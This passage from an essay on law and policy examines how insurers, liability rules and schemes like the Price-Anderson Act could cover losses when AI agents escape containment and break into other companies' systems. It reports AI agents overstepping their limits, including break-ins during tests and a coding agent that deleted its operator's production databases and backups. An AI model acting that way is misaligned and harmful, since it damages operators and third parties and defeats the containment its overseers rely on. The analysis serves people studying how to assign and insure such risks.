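Once the clinic has traced the agent to the logistics company, it still has to collect its $200,000. After most business accidents an insurer pays, and insurers can easily afford a single break-in of this size. They are much less willing to cover an escape that damages thousands of companies at once, which is also the kind most likely to bankrupt an operator.

### What makes a risk insurable

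Insurers prefer to cover losses that are accidental, measurable, largely independent of one another and bounded. House fires fit these criteria well because few owners start them on purpose, insurers have decades of records on them, a fire in Leeds does not start one in Bristol, and the damage rarely extends beyond one house and its neighbours.

The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, tested generative AI against nine criteria for insurability that a Swiss Re actuary published in 1982. Generative AI met one, had difficulty with five and failed three, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the think tank CSIS. Two of the failures were the maximum possible loss and customers knowing far more about their AI than insurers do. The paper gives the third as loss frequency in one passage and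 average loss amount in another.

An escape is accidental in that nobody at the company wanted it, but the company decides how well to contain its agents, and it may spend less on containment if an insurer will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers usually limit it by making the customer pay the first part of any loss and by inspecting the customer's precautions, but inspection is difficult when only the customer understands the system.

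Escapes are also hard to measure. Anthropic's review of its past tests found about one break-in for every 47,000 runs. The UK's AI Security Institute, according to Allen, reported unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. These counts do not conflict, because they cover different tests and different behaviour, but they give an insurer very little to base a price on. Even a good estimate would soon be out of date, because agents' abilities are changing quickly.

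The maximum loss depends on the grade of the escape. At grade 3, nobody can say in advance how many victims there will be.

### A thousand policies

The lack of independence is the most expensive problem for an insurer. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies to companies that run agents, and each company has a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. The insurer expects to pay out $10 million a year. How far a typical year departs from that average, measured by the standard deviation, depends on whether the losses happen together:

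standard deviation = L × √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here L is the size of each loss, n is the number of policies, p is the chance of a loss on each policy, and ρ is the correlation between losses on any two policies, which ranges from 0 (losses are independent) to 1 (either every policy has a loss or none does).

| | Independent losses | One flaw triggers every loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly payout | $10m | $10m |
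| Standard deviation | About $3m | About $100m |
| Payout in a one-in-200 year | $19m | $1,000m |
| Capital needed beyond the average payout | $9m | $990m |
| Price per policy, if investors want 10% a year on that capital | $10,900 | $109,000 |

European regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year of losses so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years. For a policy covering a 1% annual chance of losing $1 million, this requirement adds $900 to the yearly price if losses are independent and $99,000 if they are perfectly correlated. Few companies would buy the policy in the correlated case, where the price including the $10,000 expected loss would be $109,000 a year.

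Real losses would fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a small correlation makes them vary much more. If ρ is 0.01, the standard deviation rises from about $3 million to more than $10 million. Selling more policies doesn't solve this, because each new customer may be running the same model.

Companies that run the same model share its flaws, and a faulty update can reach all of them on the same day. An agent that copies itself can also turn one company's accident into many losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's error.

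### The victim's policy and the operator's policy

The clinic may already have the cover it needs. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British disputes law firm Stewarts, explains that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access and malicious code whoever or whatever is responsible, so it should not matter that the attacker was another company's agent. The clinic's insurer could pay for restoring the records and for the lost fees, up to the policy's limits.

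The insurer could then take over the clinic's legal claim and sue the logistics company, a right called subrogation. The liability rule would still determine whether the cost fell on the logistics company or stayed with the clinic's insurer, and so with everyone who buys cyber cover.

The logistics company is less likely to be covered. Its cyber policy mainly covers attacks on its own systems, and Stewarts doubts that an agent acting on somebody else's computers will easily count as a "system failure" under it. Errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, generally requires the victim to allege a wrongful act. Under strict liability, a victim would not have to allege carelessness, and so might bring a claim that the operator's policy did not cover. A statute might therefore have to require insurance written for liability without fault.

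Insurers also refuse to cover harm that a customer causes on purpose, and an insurer might deny a claim over an agent's deliberate break-in on that ground. Stewarts thinks policyholders should answer that only a human mind can form an intention, so the agent's conduct is not the company's intentional wrongdoing. This is sensible, but no court appears to have tested it.

A dispute over the number of events can matter just as much. Suppose the agent breaks into 50 clinics and costs each clinic $200,000. For each event, the logistics company pays the first $250,000 and its insurer pays up to $5 million of the rest. If the break-ins count as one event, the loss is $10 million and the insurer pays the full $5 million. If they count as 50 events, the insurer pays nothing, because each loss is below $250,000.

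Cyber policies are usually written for attacks by an intruder, but an agent can damage its own operator without one. In April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, a coding agent at PocketOS Software used credentials it already had to delete the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds.

### Exclusions since 2025

Many policies written before AI agents existed neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI risks, which insurers call silent cover. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks insurers cover are covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers did not account for those risks when setting premiums, and some now want to exclude them.

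Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Carrier Management (2026) gives the company's descriptions of them. Form CG 40 47 removes general liability coverage for injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" (mostly defamation and similar wrongs) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the coverage for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to policies for products and completed work.

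Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, written for American insurance agents, quotes the definition of generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including code. An AI agent built on a language model would almost certainly meet this definition. But the exclusions would change little for the clinic, because ISO had already removed most digital losses from general liability policies in the 2000s and 2010s, as Allen recounts. The new exclusions matter more for an AI agent that shuts down a hospital's equipment and injures a patient.

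The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. A defendant could therefore lose its cover merely because a claimant alleges that AI was involved. An operator sued over an escaped agent would have little cover left under these policies.

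It is unclear how many insurers use the generative AI exclusions they have filed. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. AIG has filed an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Carrier Management in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

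The attack on Hugging Face has so far led cyber insurers to clarify their policies more than to withdraw cover. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported in August that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording. QBE said it would continue to pay for conventional cyber incidents that result from AI-related events. Some in the industry were discussing exclusions for losses that a single model causes at many organisations, and for costly decisions by an agent working as designed. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* adds that insurers have begun to distinguish AI under real human supervision from fully autonomous systems.

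Verisk may also write exclusions for AI agents. Allen says the company confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting them, but Hindustan Times later reported only that it was considering them. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that if an insurer does so, Marsh will advise clients to buy elsewhere.

### Cover sold specifically for AI

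A few insurers sell policies written for AI, mostly with low limits. Munich Re's aiSure pays up to $50 million if a particular system exceeds an error rate agreed between the insurer and the customer. Armilla, which sells cover backed by insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, offers up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million.

These policies are less certain to cover a break-in. Bloomberg Law warns that some apply only to a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. The logistics company declared a forecasting agent, so its insurer could argue that breaking into a clinic was not part of forecasting. Testudo, another specialist, planned its cover for businesses that use generative AI, not companies that develop it, according to Big “I”.

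Developers face a much larger shortfall. Allen cites a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. In its stock market filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a filing, but insurers agree with Anthropic. Testudo's chief executive said that cover in the billions, which the biggest AI companies want to buy, "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

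Some of this may be a stage that new kinds of insurance go through. Insurers excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies before building a separate market for them, which took about 20 years. Abraham and Sharkey, according to Allen, expect AI to follow the same path and worries about its insurability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. Insurers also have a commercial reason to develop this market. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, predict that car insurance may decline while cover for AI agents grows.

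Ordinary break-ins will probably become insurable, because each one adds to the loss records that insurers lack. But experience will not prevent other losses from hitting many policyholders at once. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a class of dangers that falls entirely outside conventional private insurance.

### Compulsory insurance

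A legislature could require every operator to buy liability insurance before running powerful agents, as most countries require of drivers. Victims could then collect damages even if the operator couldn't pay. The operator would also have a reason to be careful if the insurer charged careless customers more.

Insurers can act as a kind of private regulator. LawAI points out that an insurer profits when risk falls after it has sold a policy, so it has a reason to monitor its customers. American car insurers fund the institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades. An insurer of AI agents might refuse cover until an outside expert confirms that a test network is closed off from the internet, a check that could have prevented Anthropic's incidents.

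The record in cyber insurance is less encouraging. Allen summarises a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on security, and asked little of their customers. Their routine payment of ransoms may have financed more attacks. Allen replies that cyber insurers never had good data on incidents or a way to verify customers' security, and that governments could provide both for AI. Insurance would also leave in place other pressures on developers, which could outweigh the incentive from premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses two of these pressures, a race for market share and overconfident founders.

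Deciding how much cover to require is harder. A $10 million requirement would protect the clinic and many victims like it, and operators could probably obtain that much. A $5 billion requirement would in practice ban the activity, because nobody sells that much cover. Legislators who want a ban should enact one directly, because developers can't use premiums to judge how dangerous their tests are if no insurer will quote one.

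### The Price-Anderson Act

The closest precedent for compulsory cover against very large accidents is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private insurers would not cover nuclear power stations at a price the utilities could afford. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, has called for compulsory liability insurance modelled on the nuclear system. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a scheme like the Act's and mentions health care and self-driving vehicles as possible uses.

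The Act divides the cost of an accident at a commercial reactor into layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The operator's private insurers | $500m per site |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all large commercial reactors, after an accident | Up to about $158m per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if needed |
| Anything above that | Nobody automatically; Congress decides | No fixed amount |

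With about 95 reactors, the first two layers come to roughly $16 billion, and the law caps liability at that total. Each owner pays at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

The federal government originally promised up to $500 million on top of private nuclear insurance, but Congress replaced that promise with the industry's own pool from 1975. Today the government licenses the reactors, enforces the insurance requirement and adjusts the amounts for inflation. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if damage exceeds the cap, but has not guaranteed any amount. The insurers' largest test was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which cost them about $71 million in claims and legal expenses.

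The Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents in the United States, has a version of strict liability. After an accident that regulators declare "extraordinary", operators give up the defence that they took reasonable care, in return for a cap on their liability. A law on AI could copy this bargain, with compulsory primary insurance, a pool that developers pay into after a disaster, liability without proof of fault, and a cap on total liability.

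Allen doubts that the nuclear model fits AI. Reactors stand in known places under a single regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of processes, and one defect could harm thousands of them at once. This is a good objection to a scheme for everyone who uses AI, but a weaker one to a scheme for the few developers that test frontier agents, since regulators could identify those developers and license their tests.

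A shared pool could also pay victims who cannot tell whose agent harmed them, but it would have few members. If it had five, each would have to promise $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's second layer of coverage, and a small developer could not join on those terms.

Allen would instead adapt the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, so that the insurance industry bears catastrophic AI losses up to a certain level and the government shares losses above it. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* values the terrorism programme mainly for its yearly data call, which requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. The same exercise for AI could show how many of an insurer's customers depend on one model. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests also passing some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which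 pay a high return but lose their value if a specified disaster happens.

### What a cap does to incentives

A cap on liability makes some worthwhile precautions unprofitable. Suppose a developer has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, and spending $1 million a year would halve that chance. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so the precaution would save society $5 million a year. A developer that could pay the whole $100 billion would take the precaution. If liability were capped at $16 billion, the developer's expected liability would be $1.6 million a year, and it would not spend $1 million to save $800,000. If other members of a pool paid most of the damages, the developer would save even less.

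Members of an insurance pool share losses, which gives them a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, American reactor operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. AI developers might do the same, though they compete more directly than electricity companies and would be reluctant to show rivals their unreleased models.

The cap on nuclear operators' liability may matter little, since the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that it was worth only about $600,000 a year per reactor. But a regulator can close a nuclear plant, and AI developers have no equivalent regulator, so a cap on their liability would be safer if it came with binding rules on containment.

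For the very worst disasters, removing the cap would not help much either. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss is again an expected harm of $10 million a year. Even a developer with $500 billion in assets can lose no more than those assets, so its expected cost is $500,000. It would not spend $1 million to halve the risk, because doing so would save it only $250,000.

### Weil's punitive damages

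Weil's proposal to add punitive damages to awards for smaller accidents would charge developers for such disasters in advance. The extra amount for each accident is

D = (P × H) / q

where P is the yearly chance of the disaster, H is the harm it would do, and q is the yearly chance of a related smaller accident. In the $10 trillion example, P × H is $10 million. If related smaller accidents happen with a 1% yearly chance, each must carry $10 million / 0.01, or $1 billion, on top of ordinary damages.

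The developer now expects to pay $10 million a year in extra damages, equal to the harm it risks. A $1 million precaution that halves the chance of both kinds of accident would reduce those expected damages by $5 million, so the developer takes it. The $1 billion is awarded once per accident, however many victims there are, because awarding it to each of 50 clinics after one escape would charge the developer 50 times for the same risk.

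Nobody can show that the chance is one in a million. If it is one in 100,000, the right award is $10 billion, and if it is one in ten million, the right award is $100 million. The calculation also requires a smaller accident that comes from the same danger. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that such accidents may be hard to find, that courts' estimates will be ad hoc and vary widely, and that companies may see hiring good lawyers as a less risky investment than improving safety.

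A developer could also reduce the smaller accidents without making a disaster less likely. Suppose it blocks the crude break-ins that clinics notice, halving their yearly chance to 0.5%. It would save $5 million a year in expected damages, even though the risk of the $10 trillion loss would not change. A court that understood this would raise the extra amount to $2 billion, but it would need to know which precautions affect which risk.

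**Constitutional limits.** In State Farm v Campbell (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would satisfy due process. Nine times the clinic's $200,000 is $1.8 million. A $1 billion award would fall within that ratio only if an accident did more than $111 million of damage.

Supporters could cite TXO v Alliance (1993), in which the court upheld a $10 million award on $19,000 of actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm. But that case involved deliberate fraud, and the potential harm was mainly to the same victim. In Philip Morris v Williams (2007), the court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, and nearly everyone who would suffer in a $10 trillion disaster is outside the clinic's case. Weil's damages differ in theory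 because they are meant to set a price and not to punish, but a court might still apply the same limits.

The scheme works only if the developer can pay $1 billion when the smaller accident happens, and insurance may not help. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports on a new ISO form, proposed for January 2026, that removes coverage for punitive damages from general liability policies. Some states, including California and New York, prohibit insurers from covering these damages on the grounds that wrongdoers should bear their own punishment. That reasoning does not apply to a careful developer, so a statute could allow or require insurance for the extra damages. Even then, OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would pay less than a third of a $1 billion award.

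Another remedy, discussed in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, is for the government to act as the insurer of last resort, as governments have for terrorism and nuclear power. A government that charged developers for this cover could collect the $10 million every year, without waiting for a smaller accident or risking a bankruptcy. It would still have to guess at the one-in-a-million chance, but one expert agency with access to test results should guess better than a series of juries. The developer would owe the charge whether or not its agents had broken into anything, so the charge itself would give it no reason to hide a break-in.
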